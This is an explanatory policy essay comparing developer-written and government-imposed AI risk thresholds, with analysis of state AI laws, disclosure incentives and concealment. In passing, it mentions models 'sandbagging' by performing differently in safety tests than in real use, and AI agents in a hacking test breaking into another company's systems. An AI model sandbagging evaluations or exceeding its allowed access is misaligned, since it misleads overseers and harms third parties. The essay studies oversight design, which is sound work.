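# Self-set and imposed risk thresholds in AI oversight: which produces more honest reporting?

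## Risk thresholds, private information and what counts as honest reporting

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose AI models and test them for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. Oversight of these companies relies heavily on thresholds, which are stated levels of capability, risk or computing power at which a developer must run more tests, add safeguards, notify a government or stop. Developers set some thresholds and governments set others. Who sets them matters because developers have private information, which is what they know about their models and safeguards that regulators do not. People who design oversight disagree about which arrangement leads developers to report more of that information truthfully.

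### Safety frameworks and three kinds of threshold

A safety framework is a developer's published document stating its thresholds, its tests and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve frameworks define thresholds by what a model can do, and eight include conditions for halting development.

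The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three companies above, describes the usual logic as "if-then". In the Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a developer first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the developer asks whether the safeguards are good enough to release the model or keep training it. So the developer judges both the model and the safeguards, and has private information about both.

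OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a broad goal. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. OpenAI's rule for Critical models is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard.

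Other thresholds are based on compute or risk. A compute threshold is a number of calculations used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act sets one at 10<sup>25</sup>. A risk threshold sets how likely a given harm is allowed to be. For instance, American aviation regulators want the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be at most one in a billion per flight-hour.

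*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes computing power as a rough proxy for capability, and capability as a better but still imperfect proxy for risk. Risk is what people care about, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes more generally that thresholds favor whatever people can quantify, even when the quantity captures only part of the danger.

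Koessler and her co-authors recommend that a company (or, better, a regulator) first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then map how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company uses from day to day. Compute serves only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

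Why not use the risk threshold directly? Mostly because the estimates are poor. AI has caused few large incidents to learn from, so the numbers come from modeling and expert judgment. The relevant knowledge is also split. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about how many attackers there are, what those attackers want and where society is vulnerable. (The developer's informational advantage is therefore large on the model and its safeguards, and much smaller on the harm that might follow.)

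Koessler and colleagues also point out that a limit fixed in advance stops a company from deciding afterward that whatever risk it found was acceptable, but gives it a reason to understate the risk instead. This is easy to do when the estimate is uncertain. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and have each one estimate only one step on the path to harm. For example, one assessor would judge how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that no assessor produces the overall estimate they might want to influence.

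### Who writes a threshold and who enforces it

Thresholds fall along a scale according to who wrote their content. Self-set thresholds, which the developer writes, are at one end. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, belongs there because Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework" and expects to keep revising it. Imposed thresholds, such as the EU's compute threshold and the aviation limit, are at the other end, and a government or other outside body writes them.

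Negotiated thresholds would fall between self-set and imposed ones, and so far they are mostly proposals. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) outlines common levels for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under this proposal, laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

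A threshold is self-set if the developer supplied its content, regardless of who enforces it. OpenAI enforces its own framework: an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. A government can also enforce thresholds it did not write. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the EU's Code of Practice asks for measurable tiers but lets the developer choose where they lie.

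In the reverse arrangement, which also exists, a government sets the threshold but still depends on the developer to measure its own model and report when the model crosses it.

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 experts in the autumn of 2024. Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have nudged people toward assuming so. Anthropic writes that its industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

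Koessler and her co-authors regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk, since the public bears that risk. Even if that is right, companies might give worse information under a regulator's threshold than under one they wrote themselves.

### Three things to misreport

A developer can misreport by proposing a laxer threshold than its own evidence supports, by misstating where a model stands relative to the threshold, or by hiding or playing down incidents.

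OpenAI's reports from the summer of 2026 include examples of the second and third subjects. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. Both are declarations, meaning statements that a model has, has not or may have crossed a threshold. The September post also discusses an incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

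Outsiders can check some of these reports more easily than others. An incident like that one has a victim, who can speak up. Anyone with enough access to the model and enough skill to test it can check a declaration. A claim about how strict a threshold should be mixes a forecast with a value judgment, and it is very hard to prove that someone did not believe it. When a regulator imposes the threshold, the developer no longer decides how strict it is, though it can still lobby over it, but the regulator still needs truthful declarations and incident reports.

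### Honest, accurate, complete, strict

A report is honest if it matches what the reporter believes, even if that belief is mistaken. OpenAI's August statement described the company's uncertainty at the time, so it would still have been honest if later tests had shown Astra to be well short of Critical. A developer can also be misled by its own tests. Among the abilities OpenAI's framework studies is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. A company fooled in this way would publish a false declaration in good faith.

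The survey respondents had a related worry that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold "whether intentionally or unintentionally". Only intentional underestimation is dishonest, but outsiders can't always tell which kind they are seeing.

Anthropic publishes risk reports with some passages removed to protect details of its training methods and the names of organizations it works with. An incomplete report can still be honest, unless the author chose the omissions to lead readers to a conclusion the author rejects.

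Strictness causes the most confusion, because a developer can report honestly against a lax threshold. Suppose a developer's framework covers only harms above $100 billion. Its tests suggest that a new model could help someone cause $50 billion of damage, and it truthfully announces that the model is below the threshold. Many people would call that threshold lax, but the announcement is honest, and anyone can read the framework and object to the number. Whether the threshold itself was honest depends on what the developer believed when it set the number. If it sincerely held that safeguards become necessary at $100 billion, it was honest but lax. If its own staff had concluded that $10 billion was the right level, the developer misreported its view when it drafted the framework, before there was any model to test.

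Baselines complicate this case. Some developers count only the risk a model adds to what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this can lead to "risk creep", where each new model adds too little risk to cross the threshold but the total keeps growing. Developers could sincerely declare every model below the threshold while this happens.

Suppose another developer sets a low threshold and promises to halt when a model reaches it. As the model gets close, the company gives it poor tools for the test, or ends the test early, and then announces that testing found no crossing. The announcement is literally true but dishonest, because it implies that the model is below the threshold when the company expects that a proper test would have found a crossing. Ranking the two companies by the strictness of their published documents would still put this one first, so any judgment of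 honesty should also consider the quality of testing. METR found an intention to draw out a model's full abilities in only seven of the twelve frameworks.

### Slack and the honesty share

Accounting researchers have a way to put a number on misreports about strictness. In a typical experiment a participant plays a manager who privately learns what a project will cost and then requests a budget. The manager keeps whatever is left over, so it pays to ask for too much. Slack is the gap between the target a party asks for and the one its private information would justify. The honesty share measures how much of the available slack the manager leaves alone:

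honesty share = 1 − (slack claimed ÷ slack available)

If the true cost is 4 and the highest allowed request is 6, a manager can claim up to 2 units of slack. A manager who asks for 5 claims one of them, so the honesty share is 1 − 1/2, or 50%. Asking for 4 would give 100%, and asking for 6 would give 0%.

The score depends on the ceiling as well as on how much the manager takes. If the ceiling rises from 6 to 8, the same request for 5 scores 75%, although the manager keeps the same amount as before. An average can also hide differences within a group. In a group with a mean of 50%, everyone might take half of what they could, or half might report truthfully while the rest take as much as they can. A regulator would want to treat those two groups differently.

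The idea carries over to AI thresholds, where slack means a trigger set too high. Suppose a developer's evidence supports extra safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. The regulator would accept any threshold up to 60%, and the developer proposes 50%. The developer has claimed 30 of the 40 available points of slack, so its honesty share is 25%. An experimenter can calculate this share in a laboratory because they assigned the true figure. With a real developer, nobody outside the company knows that figure, and people inside may disagree about it.

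### The two arguments

The argument that self-set thresholds produce more honest reporting has four premises.

1. *The developer knows more than the regulator about its models and safeguards.* It has the test results, the usage records and the staff who built the system.

2. *Writing a threshold puts that knowledge on paper.* Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if, among other things, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. An official drafting from outside would have had little basis for a test like that, and by publishing it Anthropic tells readers what it is watching for.

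3. *People are more truthful about goals they own.* Someone who picked a target has already accepted it as reasonable, and so has less reason to resent it or to game it.

4. *A self-set threshold threatens less.* The trigger cost is what a developer loses by declaring a crossing, such as a delay or expensive safeguards. A company that chose its own response expects a bearable loss, and has less to gain by keeping quiet.

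If all four hold, a regulator learns more by letting developers write the thresholds. The opposing argument has three premises, numbered on from these.

5. *A party that gains from laxity will choose laxity.* Safeguards are expensive. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the activity it monitors. A developer that sets its trigger higher puts off costs of this kind, while much of the added risk falls on other people.

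6. *A common yardstick exposes outliers.* *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes company thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified, and the result as fragmented. When every developer reports against the same level, a regulator can compare them, and a company that reports no crossing while similar models elsewhere have crossed will have some explaining to do.

7. *The developer cannot rewrite an imposed threshold when it starts to cost something.* Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, and the company substantially rewrote that policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Its reason is that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with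 the weakest protections would set the pace.

If these three hold, the regulator learns more by writing the thresholds itself. Premises 4 and 7 both assume that a developer is free to revise thresholds it wrote. Supporters of self-set thresholds expect this freedom to make the developer more willing to report a crossing, because it can accept the consequences. Opponents expect the developer to revise a threshold before crossing it, leaving nothing to report.

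## Laws that bind developers to thresholds they wrote themselves

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws that make large AI developers publish a safety framework and follow it. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin in January 2028. Each law attaches penalties to thresholds that the developer writes.

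Legislators in California and New York first passed stricter bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, and California State Assembly staff called its replacement, SB 53, "very light-touch". The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that pose certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought it into line with California's law.

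Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, attributes this to politics. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, she says legislators could pass a law only by building on the documents companies had already published. If she is right, the spread of these laws is weak evidence that anyone compared self-set thresholds with imposed ones and found that self-set thresholds produce more honest reporting.

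### What the states fix and what developers decide

The legislatures decided which companies the laws cover and what counts as a catastrophic risk. A developer is covered once it trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and heavier duties apply if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. New York and Illinois use nearly the same words.

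The developer decides how capable a model must be before that risk counts as present. Its framework must describe how it goes about "defining and assessing thresholds", along with nine other topics such as cybersecurity, outside assessment and internal governance. None of the laws prescribes a test, score, minimum level or probability. Koessler and her co-authors wanted regulators to decide how much risk is acceptable, which depends on a harm's severity and likelihood. These laws set only the severity. The developer still chooses how likely a 50-death incident must be before a model crosses its threshold and which test result corresponds to that likelihood, and the state has little basis for disputing either choice.

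New York's wording is slightly more demanding. The amending bill in the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

Developers post their frameworks online. When they release a new model, large developers also publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In July 2025, a committee of the California State Assembly proposed that developers also disclose when a model exceeds one of their thresholds and document what they did in response. The enacted law does not expressly require this. A developer could arguably comply with a summary that doesn't show how close the model came to a threshold.

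Large developers also send the state, but don't publish, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are normally due every three months and are exempt from public-records requests. A developer can set another reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state, but in New York the agency has to agree to it. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, if they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

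All three laws let a developer change its framework at any time without permission, even to loosen a threshold. The developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. So a developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold can lawfully loosen the threshold first and publish its reasons a few weeks later. The justification at least gives critics a public record to compare with what happens next.

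The provisions closest to honesty, in the sense used here, ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with a framework. They exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that sincerely states an unreasonable belief could still break the law. But a developer that sets a lax threshold and reports truthfully against it has made no false statement.

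Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets the three laws side by side. Their main differences concern timing, checking and penalties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
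| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

These penalties are small for the companies they apply to. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching an annual rate of $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, California's maximum penalty equals about 26 minutes of revenue.

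The European Union also binds developers to thresholds they wrote. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*). The Code is stricter than the state laws about form, since a developer's tiers must be measurable. It also gives the regulator more information, because the AI Office receives the framework and later updates without redactions, while the public may get only a summary. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

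### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 is called "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that because AI changes so fast, lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policy. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so lawmakers trust them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

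On this account, a lax threshold in 2026 is tolerable if the state learns enough from it to write a better rule in 2028. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much companies disclose and how well the state can check those disclosures.

So far there is little verification, meaning that someone other than the reporter sees the underlying evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries, but SB 53 gives it no right to inspect the tests behind them. The law relies instead on people inside the company. It protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections and New York has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Singer,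 Ziosi and their colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

Illinois partly adds the missing check by requiring an audit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) treats the three state laws as an apparently coordinated set, with California supplying transparency, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and bars developers from making payment depend on the result. Auditors see unredacted documents, although the developer may stop them from copying or taking notes. The state receives a redacted report. Auditors must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. An audit could expose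 a company that promised careful tests and ran poor ones, but not one that set its threshold too high, because the law doesn't require auditors to judge the threshold.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who advised on the Carnegie report and has since joined OpenAI, defends the lack of prescribed standards. In Gallagher's summary of his case, AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead instead of technocrats. The pace of change also affects reporting, because if a legislature required a test that soon measured the wrong thing, developers could report their scores honestly and still tell the state almost nothing useful.

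SB 53 itself supports Ball on this. It requires California's Department of Technology to review every year, starting by January 2027, whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies. The department has to consider whether outsiders can verify a definition and whether a developer can apply it before training begins. A count of calculations meets both criteria fairly well. A capability threshold is a better proxy for risk, but it does badly on both because nobody can apply it until a model exists and checking it takes expert testing.

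Gallagher grants that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but she argues that companies shouldn't either. She points to financial auditing, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Under either arrangement, the standards would no longer be written by the companies that gain from lax ones. But an independent board would start with less information than the developers and would have to get it from them. Ball makes a strong case against having legislators write thresholds, but gives much less reason to think that developers would put what they know into thresholds they write themselves.

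### How much the frameworks reveal

Working at the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling and her co-authors scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 0%, for a practice the framework doesn't mention, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. One researcher did the initial scoring on how companies identify, analyze and treat risks, another did the same for governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency.

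The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI's, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could improve a great deal using practices that already exist.

That room for improvement varies by area. By copying its rivals' best practices, a company would reach 75% on governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them, and 54% on risk treatment, which covers safeguards. It would reach only 28% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that contains the thresholds. Hardly any company had published a well-specified threshold for others to copy.

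The researchers' scheme for a well-specified threshold starts, like Koessler's, from a limit on acceptable risk, which a company might state as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage, together with a probability. The company then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for safeguards, and explains why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk within the limit. Every company scored below 25% on stating the limit. Many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and none published estimates of how likely or how severe its modeled risks were.

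A regulator can learn from the frameworks what each company worries about and what it dismisses. Meta describes scenarios for how a catastrophe might unfold, such as an attack, automated from start to finish, that breaks into a well-protected corporate network, and lists abilities that would make each scenario possible. OpenAI divides the risk from autonomous models into several kinds that it tracks separately. Cohere explains that it leaves out autonomy risks altogether because it considers the research behind them immature. A regulator can learn much less about the point at which a company would act, or the evidence that led the company to choose that point.

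The 18% probably overstates how little the companies disclose. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, and the researchers ignored model cards and other reports, where companies publish many of their test results. They also gave lower marks to phrases like "we may consider" than to firm promises. That is sensible for judging commitment, but a company that hasn't decided what it would do is being honest when it writes "may". SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third. These points matter less for thresholds, because most thresholds lack numbers and reasons, not firm promises.

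The researchers note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version released in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, scored above the draft thresholds on cyber tests. The company may have had a technical reason for removing the thresholds, but a developer that wanted more leeway would have done the same thing at the same time.

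### Anthropic's two documents

The twelve frameworks were voluntary when developers wrote them. Anthropic's response to SB 53 is an early sign of what a company writes when the text will be legally binding.

In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. The company already had its Responsible Scaling Policy, then in version 2.2, which scored highest in the SaferAI study. Both documents define tiers of risk, but they differ mainly in what follows when a model reaches one. The Responsible Scaling Policy tied each tier to particular safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. According to Gallagher, the Frontier Compliance Framework attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers and is "significantly thinner". Stelling and colleagues knew of both documents and scored the older one because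 it was "more comprehensive".

Anthropic said the two documents serve different purposes. When it announced the new framework, it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary view of best practice, which might go beyond legal requirements or differ from them. In the Midas Project's view, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and then minimized what the law could hold it to. Gallagher expects that if the developer with the strongest reputation for safety does this, the others will follow. She adds that an audit against the new framework would probably find full compliance, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to comply with.

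The two documents may be less separate than either side assumes. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", which it defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Responsible Scaling Policy also fits that definition. A court might have to decide whether a company with two such documents can choose which one binds it. The ban on false statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so lying about the voluntary policy could be illegal even if departing from it is not.

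### Slack or legal caution

The Frontier Compliance Framework contains slack if its tiers sit higher than Anthropic's own evidence would justify. If the tiers sit where the evidence puts them, but Anthropic promises to do less once a model reaches one, then the thresholds contain no slack and the company has weakened its response. Gallagher's criticism is about the missing safeguards, so it suggests a weaker response more than a higher threshold.

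The case also differs from a budgeting experiment, where the manager keeps the true cost secret. Anthropic published its more demanding policy alongside the legal one, so a regulator could read both and lose little information, though it could not enforce the more demanding one.

Ordinary legal caution could have produced the same pair of documents. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows exactly what would count as violating a framework under SB 53. Under the statute, good faith can excuse a false statement, but there is no matching excuse for a developer that breaks a commitment in its own framework. A company that promises specific safeguards for models it hasn't built yet therefore takes on a risk that a vaguer company avoids, even if both behave equally well. Lawyers would advise almost any client in that position to promise less. The researchers respond that frameworks are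 supposed to create this kind of accountability. That may be so, but the legal risk still gives developers a reason to leave things out.

The law seems to be only part of the reason Anthropic left out the pause commitment in December. The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for Anthropic, although a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules would hurt it much more. When the company rewrote its voluntary policy two months later, it dropped the commitment there too, even though SB 53 was much less of a threat there. This suggests that it had become unwilling to make the promise anywhere.

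The drafting history would help most in deciding between the two explanations. It would point to slack if Anthropic's safety staff argued for stricter tiers and lost because of the cost, and to caution if its lawyers cut promises whose wording a court might misread. Outsiders could see that history only through a whistleblower or a lawsuit. California could provide a cleaner test by publishing guidance on what counts as a violation, or by extending the good-faith excuse to commitments in a framework. A company that was merely cautious would then have less reason to keep its legal document thin and should move material into it from the voluntary one, while a company that wanted the slack would leave the legal document unchanged.

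Anthropic's conduct will also help show why its Frontier Compliance Framework requires so little. If the company regularly does more than the framework requires, even when that is expensive, the low requirements look like a margin for error. Cutting safeguards to the legal minimum whenever a release is at stake would suggest that the company wanted room to do so. From 2028, auditors working under the Illinois law will be well placed to see which of these happens, but the law requires them to report only where a developer falls short of its framework, not how far it exceeds it.

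## Why the consequences attached to a threshold distort reports

One of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its commitment to pause bears directly on premise 4, the claim that a self-set threshold threatens a developer less. Anthropic, not a government, had set the thresholds in its old policy, and crossing one of the higher ones would have required very costly safeguards or a pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that this gave it an incentive not to declare a crossing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, says he felt this pressure himself.

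### When declaring pays

Suppose a developer privately believes that its new model has crossed a threshold. If it declares the crossing, it pays the trigger cost, C. If it conceals the crossing, someone may find out, with probability p, and the developer then pays a fine F and suffers a loss of reputation worth R. A developer that looks only at its average loss will declare only if

C < p(F + R)

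Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derived a rule of this form for people who have done something harmful and must decide whether to confess. Offenders pay a fixed sanction if they confess, or a larger one if they keep quiet and an inspector uncovers the act. They confess when the fixed sanction is no greater than the larger one multiplied by the chance of discovery. A developer can weigh a trigger cost in the same way, although it isn't a punishment, since much of it pays for safeguards that the public wants.

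The table shows four cases, with amounts in millions of dollars. The figures are invented, although a fine of 1 matches California's maximum penalty and a fine of 600 is the most the EU could impose on a company with $20 billion in revenue.

| Trigger cost C | Fine F | Reputation loss R | Declaring pays once p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 50 | No value is high enough |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.20 |
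| 100 | 600 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 100, which the developer also pays if someone finds out | 1 | 50 | 0.66 |

With a trigger cost of 100, concealing always costs the developer less than declaring, because even certain discovery costs only 51. Cutting the trigger cost to 10 makes declaring worthwhile once the probability of discovery, p, exceeds 10/51, or about 0.20. Raising the fine to 600 has a similar effect without cutting the trigger cost.

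The other three cases favor concealment by assuming that a developer that hides a crossing escapes the trigger cost for good. The fourth case drops that assumption. If discovery also forces the developer to add the safeguards it avoided, declaring is less expensive when C < p(F + R + C), which holds once p exceeds 100/151. Real cases probably fall between the first and the fourth, because a regulator can order safeguards late but cannot undo the months in which the developer sold the model without them.

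### How authorship could change the calculation

The four terms C, F, R and p are defined without reference to who wrote the threshold. Two developers with the same values for them would therefore make the same choice, even if one had written its own threshold and the other had received it from a legislature. If premise 4 is right, authorship must change at least one of these terms.

The trigger cost is the most likely candidate, because a developer can choose a response it expects to afford, though it has to choose years ahead. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces, and it left the safeguards for its later tiers largely undefined. By 2026 it had found the safeguards for its third tier affordable, but it thought those it had in mind for higher tiers might be impossible for one company to provide alone (Anthropic, 2026).

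Crossing an imposed threshold can even harm a developer less than crossing a self-set one. Officials can attach a mild consequence to it, such as a duty to notify them. Much of what Anthropic feared from a pause was that rivals would carry on without it. Officials can reduce that disadvantage by applying the threshold to every developer, so that a rival that catches up has to stop at the same point.

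Legislatures set the fine no matter who writes the threshold, and they can lower it for companies that report their own violations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" rules, under which a company that discovers a violation through an audit, promptly discloses it and corrects it may receive a reduced penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases.

Who sets a threshold probably has a clearer effect on the chance of discovery. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that companies often rely on private, in-house tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify a crossing. Their definitions also differ. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm a model is likely to cause, while OpenAI's High threshold depends on what the model can do, so a model could meet OpenAI's definition but not Google DeepMind's. If OpenAI declared a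 crossing and Google DeepMind said nothing about a similar model, outsiders couldn't conclude that Google DeepMind was hiding something. A shared definition and a shared test would make such silence more suspicious, which supports premise 6.

Reputation is harder to assess. A company that secretly breaks its own promise looks worse than one that breaks a rule it always said was misguided. GovAI thinks Anthropic's pause commitment raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. But a company can also damage its reputation by openly changing its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments "a matter of trust".

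That criticism matters because a developer that wrote its own threshold can rewrite it instead of declaring or concealing. Suppose rewriting causes a loss of 20, mostly from bad publicity, while C is 100 and F + R is 51 as before. If p is 0.5, the expected loss from concealment is 25.5, so the developer rewrites the threshold. If p is 0.1, the expected loss from concealment is only 5.1, so the developer conceals. Critics who punish open revisions may therefore push some companies toward concealment, unless the chance of discovery also rises. An imposed threshold largely removes the option to rewrite (premise 7).

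Premise 4 therefore holds only in a weaker form. A self-set threshold is less of a threat to the developer if the developer foresaw the consequences of crossing it, or can easily loosen it when it turns out to be wrong. But if the developer loosens it, the regulator gets no declaration.

### The ratchet effect

So far the developer has made one decision and faced its consequences. In practice, it also has to consider how a regulator will use the developer's current information next year.

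Soviet planners created this problem for factory managers. When a factory met or beat its target, planners raised the target in later years, which gave the manager a reason to hold back (Bhaskar, *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*). This incentive to hide good performance is called the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, modeled the manager as weighing a larger reward now against more ambitious targets later.

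Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1985), in *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, added a planner who can't promise in advance how it will revise the targets. Their basic model has two periods, and the planner doesn't know whether a firm is productive. A productive firm can pass for an unproductive one by producing less. That costs it some profit in the first period, but the planner stays unsure and sets easier terms in the second. If the firm reveals its productivity, the planner tightens the terms until the firm has no surplus left. So the firm hides its ability when the profit it gives up now is less than the discounted profit it protects later. In a middle range, it hides some of the time. Tirole and Laffont (1988) later found, in another two-period model, that able and less able agents tend to behave alike, so the planner learns little.

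A developer writing a safety framework could face a similar choice. Suppose the earlier developer, whose evidence supports extra safeguards once a model completes 20% of a set of dangerous tasks, can publish a threshold of either 20% or 50%. The following figures are again invented and in millions of dollars.

- In year one, its models are nowhere near either level. Publishing 20% costs nothing and earns goodwill worth 5.
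- In year two, its models are getting close, and the regulator turns whatever the developer published into a legal minimum. Being unable to loosen a 20% threshold costs the developer 12 more than being unable to loosen a 50% one.

If the developer values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, the later loss is worth 9.6 today. That is more than the goodwill is worth, so the developer publishes 50%. If it had expected its threshold to remain voluntary, it would have published 20%, because it could have loosened the threshold later.

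The regulator could get the truthful figure by making the early reward larger than 9.6. Freixas and his co-authors found that a planner may do best to pay a bigger bonus in the first period than it would in a one-period relationship. The regulator could also promise never to use the figure. The 1983 version of their paper explains that such promises are hard to believe because planners who can design a scheme can also change it, their successors may not feel bound by it, and new information may give them good reason to revise it. Legislatures' promises are hard to believe for the same reasons.

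The "trust but verify" case for SB 53 more or less openly describes a ratchet, since it treats companies' disclosures as material for later rules. This has already happened once in a milder form, when legislators built on the companies' frameworks, as Anthropic had hoped they would. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes going further by translating companies' own wording into common minimums that outsiders could audit and governments could eventually enforce. Its proposed minimum for automated AI research already covers the language of all three leading companies.

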